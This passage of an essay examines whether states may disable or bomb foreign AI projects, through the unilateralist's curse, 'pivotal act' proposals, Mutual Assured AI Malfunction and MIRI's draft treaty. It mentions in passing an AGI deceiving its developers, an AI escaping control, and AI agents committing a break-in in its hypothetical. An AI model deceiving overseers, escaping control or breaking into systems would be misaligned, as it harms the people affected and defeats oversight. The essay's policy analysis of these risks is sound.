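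Iran also provides the closest thing to a test of Baruch's idea of punishment without a veto. When the Council approved a nuclear deal with Iran in 2015, it allowed any party to the deal to complain of a serious breach. UN sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so Iran's friends could not protect it with a veto. But a permanent member that had complained could veto that vote and ensure that the sanctions returned. The United States tried to use the procedure in 2020, but almost every other Council member objected that it had left the deal two years earlier. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, though Russia and China called the procedure invalid.

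### Why a finding does not appoint an enforcer

The IAEA board's vote of June 2025 was about as independent as a political body's vote is likely to be, but it gave Israel no right to attack. The board decided whether Iran had declared its material and answered inspectors' questions. It did not consider whether Iran was about to attack anyone, whether negotiations might work or how many people a raid would kill. A state can break its safeguards agreement without being close to launching an armed attack, just as A can break a testing rule without its agents harming anyone.

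Separating the finding of a breach from the decision to attack also protects the inspectors' work. If a finding automatically allowed an attack, accused governments would have good reason to keep inspectors out, and board members who feared war would have reason to vote against the evidence. Attackers can weaken this protection without changing any rule, as Israel did by striking the day after the board's vote.

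The drawback of the separation is that the Council may do nothing about a proven violator, especially one that is a permanent member or has an ally with a veto. A deadlock does not transfer the Council's powers to individual states, although Suárez would say that someone must then act. Other states can still end trade or withhold technology. They can also take countermeasures if they meet the conditions, and defend themselves if an attack becomes imminent. An independent finding that A had run unsafe tests would make it much easier for Y to justify an asset freeze, but Y would still need the Council's permission or a valid claim of self-defence to bomb the data centre.

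### From reactors to data centres

Uranium enrichment leaves tiny particles that nuclear inspectors can collect by wiping a surface with a cloth, and these particles show how far the enrichment went. A large data centre is easy to find from its size and electricity use, but neither shows what the chips are doing. The same building could train a dangerous model one day and process hospital records the next. Even a thorough inspection would depend on records and software that A controls.

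Baruch's licensing rule would help with this. If X had joined a treaty that banned unlicensed data centres above a certain size, inspectors could report a breach without judging what A was using the building for. Baruch expected the line between dangerous and safe atomic work to move, and wanted it revised regularly. The line would probably move faster in AI, where better methods can produce the same capability with fewer chips. A state that had not joined the treaty would have no duty to apply for a licence.

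Warning time is also harder to estimate for AI. Baruch could count the months needed to build a bomb, and the IAEA uses a standard quantity of uranium to judge how many bombs a stockpile could supply. AI has no agreed equivalent. A's engineers may not know what a model can do until they have trained it, and they could then copy its weights to another country within hours. Y would be tempted to strike early because it might not get another chance, but its estimate of the danger would be much less reliable than Israel's estimate of a reactor's progress. Israel bombed Osirak before it started operating to avoid releasing radioactive material, a reason that does not apply to a data centre.

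Civilian use is an old problem, since Resolution 487 defended Iraq's right to peaceful nuclear work. But most AI activity is civilian and private. Chesterman (2025) notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. Governments usually run the nuclear programmes that other states attack, so there is less doubt about who is responsible. A's data centre may belong to a company from a third country and have customers in a dozen more, including Y. If Y bombed it to stop A, Y would harm the company and all its customers, and would probably destroy the logs that could show whether Y had been right.

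## 2016 to 2025: proposals to stop another's AI by acting alone

Israel and the United States had an interest in the verdict on Iran, as most governments do when they judge a rival's weapons programme. Many people who propose stopping other people's AI projects do seem to care about everyone's survival, but letting each possible judge act alone would lead to too many mistakes even if all of them had perfect motives.

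### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. In one example, each of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and releases the particles, which cools the planet for all twenty.

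The three philosophers assume that each country wants what is best for the world and is as likely to overestimate the benefits as to underestimate them. But the country with the highest estimate effectively decides for all of them, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. The winner of an auction often pays too much for the same reason.

Suppose the step would do harm, and each of *n* judges independently has a probability *p* of wrongly favouring it. The step is avoided only if all *n* judge correctly, so the probability that somebody acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, suppose ten states could each disable A's data centre, and doing so would be a mistake. If each state independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to do it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

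This calculation assumes that the states make their mistakes independently. They may not, since allies share intelligence. Suppose instead that there is a 3% chance of one faulty report misleading all ten, and that each state otherwise has a 2% chance of making its own mistake. Each state is still wrong about 5% of the time, but the risk for the group is different:

| How the mistakes arise | Chance of wrongful action if any state may act | Chance of wrongful action if six of the ten must agree |
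|---|---|---|
| Each state errs independently | About 40% | About 3 in a million |
| Some mistakes are shared, as above | About 21% | About 3% |
| All mistakes are shared | 5% | 5% |

Shared mistakes make unilateral action less dangerous than the formula suggests, but they also remove much of the benefit of a vote.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone, and describe three ways to do it. The simplest is for everyone to share their evidence and reasoning, though they may still disagree afterwards, and sometimes the information is too dangerous to share.

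Each judge can also allow for the curse. A state that alone wants to act should consider that it may have made the largest mistake. In one version of the model, the true values of possible steps and the errors in estimating them both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each of two judges should then act only if it estimates a benefit above 0.54, and each of four only if it estimates one above 1. The more states that could disable A's data centre, the stronger the evidence each should require before acting.

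The last way lets people keep their opinions but asks them to defer to the group when they act. They can follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or, if they cannot communicate, act only if they think a majority would agree. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that following national law may not help with an international problem, because the country most in favor of an action will probably permit it first. In an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), they also recommend building institutions that make such situations rarer, especially in matters of global importance.

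It is hard to say who should vote. If only states able to disable a data centre may vote, the result may favour action, because some states will have avoided acquiring that ability out of caution. There is also a moral case for including everyone the decision would affect, certainly including X. But a state that intends to act regardless of the result is asking others to accept a restraint that it rejects.

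The same mathematics applies to vetoes. If each of the Security Council's five permanent members has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a good resolution, the chance that at least one blocks it is about 23%. Locke's rule that everyone may punish therefore leads to too much action, and Gromyko's rule that every great power must agree leads to too little. A majority vote avoids both problems if the voters decide independently.

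The curse is only a partial argument against acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action may have done more good than harm historically, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret American documents about the Vietnam War. They suggest that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. The curse also matters only when the step is harmful. If disabling a data centre would save the world, and each of ten states had an even chance of realising this, at least one would almost certainly act. People who are sure that inaction means disaster therefore have grounds to favour unilateral action, although the model gives them reason to doubt their certainty.

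The model leaves out self-interest. A rival that profits when A closes is more likely to convince itself that A is dangerous, so its *p* is higher. Replacing self-interested judges with honest ones would lower the risk, but it might still be high if there were many judges and each could act alone.

### One developer against the rest

Some people in the AI safety community have proposed giving the decision to a single developer. The proposal concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person across most kinds of work. Its supporters call a single step large enough to put humanity on a safer course a "pivotal act". The researcher Andrew Critch had heard the argument from dozens of people by 2022, though he says that the leading laboratories did not seem to accept it. Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, sets it out roughly as follows:

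1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers take great care to make its goals match human values.
2. If the first developer to build a safe AGI lets the others continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one.
3. The first developer should therefore use its AGI to shut down all the others by force.

Critch accepts the first two steps but rejects the conclusion, because the developer does not have to do everything itself. It will probably have other surprising capabilities to show before it has AGI, and these could persuade influential outsiders to support regulation.

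He also argues that merely having such a plan is harmful. A company that intends to attack its neighbours will find it hard to work with them, and its own staff may start to suspect each other of disloyalty. Rival developers will hear of the plan from people who change jobs, become afraid and take more risks to win the race. If the company gets a powerful system, its staff will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them. The AGI might also be deceiving them, and attacking the other laboratories would then be a terrible first task to give it.

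The second step is also open to doubt. One reader replied that a developer with a safe AGI might protect people in other ways, such as deploying vaccines against a new virus or deterring attacks. Whether that would be enough depends on how much dangerous AI favours attackers over defenders, which nobody knows.

The main reply to Critch is that regulation may never come. One reader wrote that supporters of pivotal acts usually imagine a world where most institutions do not care about the danger, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. A contributor to *pivotal acts means something specific*, a forum discussion, argues that AGI destroys the world by default and that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future without some major deliberate act. Critch's follow-up essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, suggests that many people and institutions could change humanity's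 course through many acts. This would be slower and harder to coordinate, but he thinks it might be more practicable and require less extreme risk-taking.

Like Suárez, the plan's supporters argue from necessity, but their case is weaker. Suárez's prince had at least suffered a wrong, while most of the developers the plan would stop have harmed nobody and may never do so. The plan also requires the developer that acts to judge that its own AGI is safe and that everyone else's will not be. It has an interest in both conclusions, since it would end up as the only company in the industry. If several developers adopted the plan, the first to act might well be the one that most overestimated the safety of its own AGI, because the others would still be running tests.

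Critch thinks humanity should have an emergency way to shut down an AI that has escaped control, or a project that an irresponsible country runs unsafely, but he objects to giving AI developers that power. The distinction is sensible, but he does not say which institution should have the power instead, and a government that gives it to itself may be as partial as the developers.

### Yudkowsky's rogue data centre

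In a 2023 article in *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international agreement to halt development of the most advanced AI. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he wrote that if a country that had not signed broke the moratorium, the states that had signed the agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

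This arrangement is better than leaving the decision to one company. The signatories would stop their own laboratories too, so they could not use the rule to win a race among themselves. They would also look for a large building full of chips, which is easier to identify than an intention to do harm.

If the signatories to a moratorium bomb a country that has not signed it, they punish that country for breaking a rule that other states made for it. A treaty among the signatories would not remove that country's protection under the UN Charter. The signatories may also have selfish reasons to enforce the moratorium, since a halt preserves the lead of whoever is ahead when it begins.

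Yudkowsky's sentence also leaves open whether one signatory could order the strike alone. If any of them could, the unilateralist's curse would apply to all of them. Requiring a vote would make the curse much weaker, unless they all relied on intelligence from one member.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They doubt that rival powers would honour a voluntary moratorium, and think fear of each other will restrain states more reliably than promises.

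"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a country that built superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could either use it to dominate its rivals or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore threaten to disable any project that seemed likely to produce superintelligence, and each state would hold back because it expected this. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because the victim could destroy the attacker in return.

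Readers have often confused the paper's prediction that great powers will behave this way by default with its claim that a stable version of MAIM would be good for the world. In a comment below *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an article by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, a defender of the paper concedes that the distinction "could have been clearer".

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, treats the claims separately. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China is the worried rival. He breaks the prediction into three parts and gives his own probability for each:

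| Part of the prediction | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China interferes enough to delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 25% for the whole prediction. The estimates are only one researcher's judgment, but a prediction that depends on several fairly likely steps can still be unlikely overall. Another reason for doubt is that a government can be very alarmed by a rival and still do nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, although it had nuclear weapons and China did not yet have any.

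Delaney thinks that whether MAIM would be good depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would help make AI safe, and how one values a future that China and the United States share. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly go wrong without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one.

Neither claim shows that a state is entitled to disable another's project. Governments predictably spy on each other, and some spying may prevent wars, but nobody concludes that the government spied on has no right to complain. In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks and compare themselves to the strategists who analysed nuclear deterrence. They also contrast MAIM with pivotal acts. But the paper does recommend that states improve their ability to disable each other's projects, agree not to fortify their data centres, and use the threat of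 disruption to demand inspections. Under these recommendations, a target would have to accept its rivals, at least to some degree, as judges of its AI.

MAIM does treat the rivals as equals, which Vattel would have approved of. The United States could disable a dangerous Chinese project, but it would have to leave its own projects open to disruption by China. But according to the paper, a state should expect to lose its project if *any* rival thinks the risk unacceptable. This is the unilateralist's curse again, because the most frightened rival decides for everyone. Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that the threat is meant to prevent dangerous projects from starting, so that nobody has to carry it out, and that a mistaken disruption does far less harm than a mistaken failure to act. That is true if the disruption doesn't lead to further conflict, but it may.

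### Thresholds, visibility and escalation

Wildeford and Delaney object that AI development has no event as recognizable as a nuclear attack. A developer can improve its models in many small steps, none of which looks like a reason to risk war. MIRI adds that a model trained to write better software may also become better at AI research without anyone intending it.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and design their successors without human researchers. They add that deterrence does not need exact lines. Nobody knows how destructive a cyberattack would have to be before the United States responded with nuclear weapons, but no rival has wanted to test that threshold. Laws, too, often rely on vague words such as "reasonable".

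Vague words work in law because a court that is neither the accuser nor the accused eventually decides what was reasonable. Under MAIM, the state that disables a project decides whether the project crossed the threshold. The threshold may also cover many ordinary businesses, since Hendrycks and Khoja write that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. If Y treated every such plan as a bid for world domination, it would have a reason to act against most of the industry, including its own firms.

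Even a clear threshold is useful only if rivals can tell when a project has crossed it. Developers often fail to predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service knows less than they do. MIRI also finds the original paper's argument circular. A state is supposed to gain inspections by threatening to disable a rival's project, but it needs the inspections to know when to make the threat. It could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would look a lot like blackmail. MIRI prefers earlier thresholds that are easier to monitor, such as making advanced chips or concentrating many chips in one place. This resembles Baruch's rule against unlicensed atomic plants and has a similar drawback, because it would delay useful AI along with the dangerous kind.

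Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond, and that fear of disruption would encourage states to accept inspections. They may be right about inspections in states that expect to gain from openness. But they also compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which led Iran to stop cooperating with inspectors.

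Wildeford and Delaney doubt that rivals would make the threat credibly. They point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could also resist by protecting its projects better and promising massive retaliation.

The disruption might not work either. MIRI reports that in war games about AI, the United States and China commonly interfered with each other's projects, but this only slowed them down. A state determined to prevent superintelligence would then have to threaten things unrelated to AI. Theorists of deterrence call this "punishment", because the threatened harm goes beyond making the forbidden project fail. The aim may still be to prevent a future wrong rather than to punish a past one. But the range of possible targets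 becomes much larger, and the people who suffer may have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a sequence of small steps gives the target time to see how serious its rivals are and to negotiate. If it still continues, they argue, this confirms its hostile intentions. The inference is risky, because X might protect its laboratories simply because Y keeps interfering with them, and that defense would then count as evidence against X. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more cautious. It considers a similar arrangement as one of several possible futures and expresses considerable uncertainty about whether it would arise or remain stable.

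Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM can work even if the target never learns who disrupted its project, because the fear of disruption is enough. This may be true of deterrence, but anonymity removes the last check on the state acting as judge. If nobody knows which state acted, nobody can hold it responsible for a mistake or make it explain its evidence, and X may blame the wrong country.

### Whether the law allows it

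Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these words better describe the pursuit of total dominance through AI, and that the threat is a form of self-defence. They suggest that a bid for such dominance could count as an act of war. They accept that few people now see AI development this way, but expect norms to change as governments understand the danger. They compare this to nuclear deterrence, which would have seemed absurd in 1930.

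Norms may well change, but a state cannot rely today on a rule that other states might adopt later. The nuclear comparison does not help much either, because deterring an attack on one's own country is easier to call self-defence than disabling a foreign laboratory that has attacked nobody.

Before anyone had proposed MAIM, two American law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, asked whether existing law would allow the United States to interfere with China's AI research. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, which summarises their 2024 book chapter, they conclude that the research is "extremely unlikely" to amount to a use of force or an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not claim self-defence.

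The most obvious breach that could justify countermeasures would be a prohibited intervention, in which one state coerces another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Training a powerful model does not normally coerce anybody, and Corn and Jensen conclude that in most cases AI research would not be a prohibited intervention. It therefore seldom gives a rival grounds for countermeasures.

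This analysis applies to A's research, not to a break-in by A's agents. If X knowingly allowed such a break-in, Y could still have grounds for countermeasures.

Corn and Jensen also argue that Y might not need any of these justifications. They find no rule against sabotage by computer in itself, just as there is none against espionage. Interference is unlawful if it amounts to force, which it usually would not, or if it is coercive. Whether it is coercive depends largely on what the interfering state is trying to achieve, and there is very little state practice to go by. Some carefully limited operations might therefore break no rule, although Corn and Jensen say they are not recommending them.

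Other lawyers would object that damaging computers on another state's territory violates that state's sovereignty, even without force or coercion. The International Court's ruling on Britain's minesweeping in the Corfu Channel gives them some support, but governments disagree about whether sovereignty is a separate rule for cyber operations. MAIM is also hard to fit into the exception that Corn and Jensen describe. A state that disrupts a rival's project to make it abandon superintelligence is trying to dictate a national policy, which looks like coercion, and bombing a data centre would plainly be a use of force.

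If Corn and Jensen are right, Y has no legal claim against A's research but may still be free to interfere with it in minor ways. The conditions on countermeasures would not apply to such interference, and X would be equally free to interfere with laboratories in Y.

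## 2025 and 2026: a draft treaty that permits force against AI projects

Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes on rogue data centres left open who would decide that a data centre was rogue. In November 2025, four researchers at his institute, MIRI, tried to settle this with a draft treaty that includes a governing council, deadlines for answering accusations and rules on the use of force. They published it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They want to stop everyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which may take decades, but they admit that governments lack the political will to sign such an agreement today. The conference version, published in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), makes the same case but refers readers to the longer paper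 for the treaty's articles.

### What counts as a breach, and who decides

Since a model's abilities are hard to predict, the draft limits the computation used to train it. Members may not allow a training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and runs above 10²² need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep the hardware in a monitored facility.

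This resembles Baruch's licensing rule for atomic plants. Article II goes further by presuming that any unauthorised training run above the limits aims at superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The presumption makes cheating much easier to prove, but it will often be false. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and many of those developers were probably only trying to sell a chatbot.

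Article III gives the power to judge to an Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. Both must agree before the Council can act. It approves inspections, sets policy and appoints the head of a technical body that tracks chips and monitors training. Each member can also veto that body's decisions. Other governments may attend meetings by invitation but cannot vote. Under Article XIV the Council can amend the agreement by itself, so a government that joins also accepts any changes the United States and China later agree on.

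Scher and colleagues defend this as realistic. They argue that no agreement could work without the two countries that lead in AI, and that a small Council can change the rules quickly when the technology changes. They also expect that the Council may admit other powerful states. These are good reasons to give the United States and China a lot of influence, but weaker reasons to make them the only judges.

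### From accusation to airstrike

Under Article XI, any member may accuse another of a breach. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. An accuser who is not satisfied may ask the Council to rule. When the Council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions".

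The actions allowed under Article XII range from hacking to seizing chips and bombing data centres. Any single member may take them, without the Council's recommendation, if it has "credible evidence" that someone is breaking the limits in order to build superintelligence, or is about to. The draft does not define credible evidence. The target can be another member or a state that never joined. The draft bases this permission on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, under an interpretation that allows pre-emptive action because the threat is so large and could develop so fast.

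The article puts several conditions on a member that acts:

- The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the member must first try other approaches, such as sanctions, freezing assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- The member must limit harm to civilians wherever practical, but "subject to mission requirements", which is a rather large exception.
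- It may not annex territory, seize resources or try to change the government.
- It must publish a statement that explains its purpose, names its targets and sets out what would make it stop. It need not publish its evidence.
- It must stop when the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended, when the target verifiably gives up the chips, or when the member itself decides that the threat is over.

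Other members promise not to treat a "measured" action as a provocation or respond to it with sanctions or reprisals. The Council then reviews every action and may use its Article XI powers against a member that acted unnecessarily, disproportionately or against the wrong target.

The public statement is an improvement on the American strikes against Syria, in which the United States made no demand that Syria could meet. But the member may publish it when the attack begins, or later if security requires, so the target might not learn the conditions for peace until it is already under attack.

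Scher and colleagues hope the deadlines in Article XI are short enough that members will wait for a ruling before acting. But they concede that "no agreement can prevent a party from taking protective actions that they deem necessary" for their own security.

### Firm A on the treaty's clock

The draft regulates training, chips and research, so a break-in by agents that A had trained lawfully would probably not breach it, and B would have to seek compensation some other way. Suppose investigators in Y trace the break-in back to X and find signs that A is training a more capable successor on 10,000 H100s at a hidden site. Y, a member of the agreement, complains on a Monday morning.

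| Time | If X is a member | If X never joined |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | Y notifies X and the Council, and may ask for an inspection | Y may inform the Council, but nobody has to inform X |
| Tuesday, 9 p.m. | X must have acknowledged the complaint | X owes no reply |
| Saturday, 9 a.m. | X must have explained itself | X owes no explanation |
| No deadline | The United States and China decide whether to inspect; if both agree, X must open the site within 24 hours | The Council may ask X for information, which X may refuse |
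| No deadline | The Council rules on whether X broke the agreement | X has no right to a hearing |
| At any time | Y may attack if it has credible evidence and considers the matter an emergency | The same |
| After an attack | The Council reviews it; X may complain, but may not retaliate against a "measured" action | The Council reviews it; X cannot complain under Article XI, but has not promised to hold back |

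The draft sets two deadlines for the accused but none for the judges. If the Council agreed to an inspection on Monday, inspectors could be inside by Tuesday. But if either member stalled, Y would still have no ruling even if X met every deadline.

Even the fast deadlines may be too long. By the drafters' figures, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so 10,000 would need a little over a day. If A started on Monday morning, it would cross the limit on Tuesday afternoon, before X had to acknowledge the complaint, and Y could plausibly call that an emergency.

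But crossing the limit is poor evidence of imminent disaster. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ because it is below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, which leaves some room for better algorithms. Such a cautious limit is sensible as grounds for an inspection but much harder to defend as a trigger for an airstrike. Article II obscures this problem by presuming that every unauthorised run above the limit is an attempt to build superintelligence. The drafters would answer that governments have to stop a dangerous model before its training ends, because controlling its use afterwards would require far more invasive measures. That is a good argument for inspecting A's site on Monday night, but it does not show that A's next model would be dangerous.

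### Judgment before review

Y decides whether its evidence is credible, whether the matter is an emergency, whether bombing is proportionate, and when the danger has passed. The Council gives its opinion only after the bombing, when the data centre and its logs have probably been destroyed. The unilateralist's curse makes this weakness worse, because the draft gives every member the same permission and is meant for nearly every country to join.

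Later review is still useful because a government that expects it may act more carefully. The judges at Nuremberg insisted on such review for claims of self-defence. But the review in Article XII is more lenient than the ordinary law of state responsibility, under which a state that wrongly attacks another owes full reparation. The draft's listed remedies do not include compensation for X or for the hospital that rented space in the building.

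The drafters' best reply is that governments will attack anyway if they are frightened enough. They cite the attacks on Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2025, which support that prediction but do not show that the attackers were entitled to act. Similar agreements usually leave the possibility of force unstated, but Scher and colleagues think that stating it will deter cheating and let the agreement limit what an attacker may do. MIRI's *Summary* adds that the aim is to prevent wars by giving governments alternatives, including inspections, a way to resolve disputes and an orderly way to leave.

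This is a persuasive case for writing down limits on force, but a treaty can limit force without permitting it. Members could promise to publish a statement, protect civilians and accept review whenever they used force, and leave the UN Charter to determine whether they had a right to use it. In Article XII, all the other members also promise not to punish an attack that meets its conditions. Fear of sanctions is one of the few things that now discourage a strong state from attacking a weaker one, and the other members would have to decide, before the Council had reviewed the attack, whether to refrain from punishing it.

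The draft already contains quicker and milder tools that could replace early strikes. The technical body can order a pause in a training run that it monitors. Its head can immediately tighten the limits for up to thirty days when delay would be dangerous. Article VII mentions chips that the Council could switch off remotely if it could not verify their use. The drafters also suggest hardware locks that would stop new chips from working unless several countries renewed their licences. Governments can undo most of these measures if the accusation proves false. But none of the measures would help much against a hidden site full of old chips, the case that worries the drafters most.

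### A Council that may be judging itself

MIRI's summary describes the Council as a possible "neutral arbitrator". It could be fairly neutral in a dispute between two small countries. But the states most able to build superintelligence are members of the Council, and the draft does not require an accused member to step aside.

Suppose China accuses the United States of hiding a data centre. The United States can veto both an inspection and a finding that it broke the rules, as China could if it were accused. But the accused country cannot veto an attack under Article XII, and the accuser can also impose its own sanctions. A deadlock would therefore leave two nuclear powers with less information about a possible breach, but still permitted to use force.

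The Council could be just as lenient towards an enforcer. If the United States bombed A's data centre and the Council reviewed the attack, a finding against the United States would apparently need that country's own vote.

Excluding interested parties, as the League of Nations did over Mosul, does not work in a Council of two. If the United States could not vote on China's complaint, China would be the only judge left. A Council of two also fails Koons's condition that no single member should be able to decide a case, because either member can block action. The Council would need enough other members to reach a decision when the United States, China or both had to stand aside.

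The draft treaty addresses distrust by letting the United States and China each check the facts for themselves. Under Article X, the technical body must give both countries everything it learns, unfiltered, and each also runs its own intelligence effort. This would help them trust an agreement with each other. It would help X less, because the Council has to share only "appropriate information" about a complaint, which may not be enough for X to answer the charge.

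The United States and China might still protect third countries by disagreeing, since China would have little reason to approve a false American accusation against a friendly state. But they share an interest in staying ahead of everyone else. Under the draft, people may keep using powerful models that already exist, but a latecomer may not train a new one of the same size. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American lead, presumably because China would have time to catch up in other ways. However, both countries' lead over the rest of the world would be much safer.

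MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) instead compares the members of the agreement to wartime allies, such as Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union against Hitler, who put aside their quarrels because they faced a greater danger. The essay argues that some people want superintelligence too badly for threats to deter them, so the coalition must make it impossible for them to build it.

This explains well why rivals might cooperate, but not why anyone should accept their verdicts. The Allies did not need Churchill to be impartial about Germany. Wartime allies also usually know who the enemy is, while the members of this coalition would have to decide whether a particular data centre was a threat. In the essay's scenario, one of the two powers may be fairly sure superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has only enough doubt to hesitate, so they could disagree about almost every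 borderline case.

### What the Chemical Weapons Convention does differently

Much of the draft treaty's procedure comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which nearly every state has joined. Its members must answer requests for clarification within ten days and can demand a surprise inspection, called a challenge inspection, of any site in another member state.

The convention also has an Executive Council, with 41 members from all regions of the world. When a member state requests a challenge inspection, it goes ahead unless three quarters of the Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, an inspection happens only if both members of its Council approve. Under the convention's rule, a powerful state could not block an inspection of its own laboratory, and Y would have much less excuse for acting before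 an inspection.

The convention also does not authorize individual members to use force. Its bodies can suspend an offender's rights and recommend joint measures that international law allows, and they refer the gravest cases to the UN. The drawback is that enforcement can then depend on the Security Council, which may do nothing, as happened over Syria. And in the convention's first 25 years no member requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because a government looks foolish if it accuses another and inspectors find nothing. MIRI's drafters could reply that slow or unused procedures are tolerable for nerve gas, but not for an AI that might need to escape only once to kill everyone. That argument supports shorter deadlines, but not giving the accused a veto.

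### States that never joined

If X is a member, it has agreed to the limits, although the Council may have changed them since. It has also agreed in advance that other members may use force against it. International lawyers doubt that advance consent would make every later attack lawful, particularly if X objected when the attack came. A state's duties under the UN Charter also override its duties under other treaties, so the members could not widen the right of self-defence through their own treaty.

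If X never joined the treaty, it has not agreed to its limits. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties states the long-standing rule that a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent. Even a signature may not be enough, as when the International Court of Justice refused that same year to hold West Germany to a treaty rule on dividing the seabed because it had signed the treaty but never ratified it. Treaty rules can bind outsiders if they become general custom, but that requires widespread practice by states that believe they are following the law, and there is no such practice for a new limit on training runs.

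Members may still treat outsiders differently in some ways. For example, the draft bans members from selling AI chips to outsiders, and such a ban is usually lawful if no other treaty requires the sale. But the promise in Article XII not to retaliate for attacks binds only members. If Y bombed A's data centre and X had not joined the treaty, X could claim that it was the victim of an armed attack and defend itself, and friendly states that had also stayed out could help it.

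A state that leaves the agreement remains a possible target under it. The state must give twelve months' notice and, in that time, hand over its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently unusable. The drafters cite the UN sanctions on North Korea as a precedent. North Korea had withdrawn from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. But those sanctions came from the Security Council, whose authority North Korea had accepted by joining the UN, and they did not permit any state to bomb the country.

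The drafters' strongest reply is that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea left it to do the same. The world has survived those failures so far, but in the drafters' view it could not survive even one outsider building superintelligence. This explains why the members cannot ignore X, but it doesn't give them authority over it. Y could claim self-defence without any agreement if A really were days from releasing something that would kill everyone. Otherwise Y would lack that right, and other states could not create it by signing a treaty.

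Scher and colleagues expect most outsiders to join voluntarily, because members can keep and buy AI chips under supervision. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but cannot easily sign treaties. For Taiwan, they suggest copying the arrangement under which it already considers itself bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty's principles and accepts inspections. Both methods require consent, so if a state refuses, the members could ask the Security Council to impose the limits, since its binding decisions apply to every UN member. The United States and China are permanent members of the council, so their agreement would remove two of the five possible vetoes.

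### A compute cap without permission to attack

A treaty against dangerous AI does not have to authorise force. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) uses the same limit of 10²⁴ operations but makes the government where the training takes place the first enforcer. Every member must develop and regularly test a plan for halting a dangerous training run on its own territory. Members report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means under Article 33 of the Charter. They also promise to negotiate the creation of an international agency to enforce the treaty.

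In the hidden-site case, Y would ask X to use its emergency plan to stop A. X has clear authority over A, and its police can enter the building without starting a war. They can also preserve the logs, which bombing would destroy. X may want its own company to succeed, but after regularly practising how to stop a training run, it would find it awkward to claim that it could not do so.

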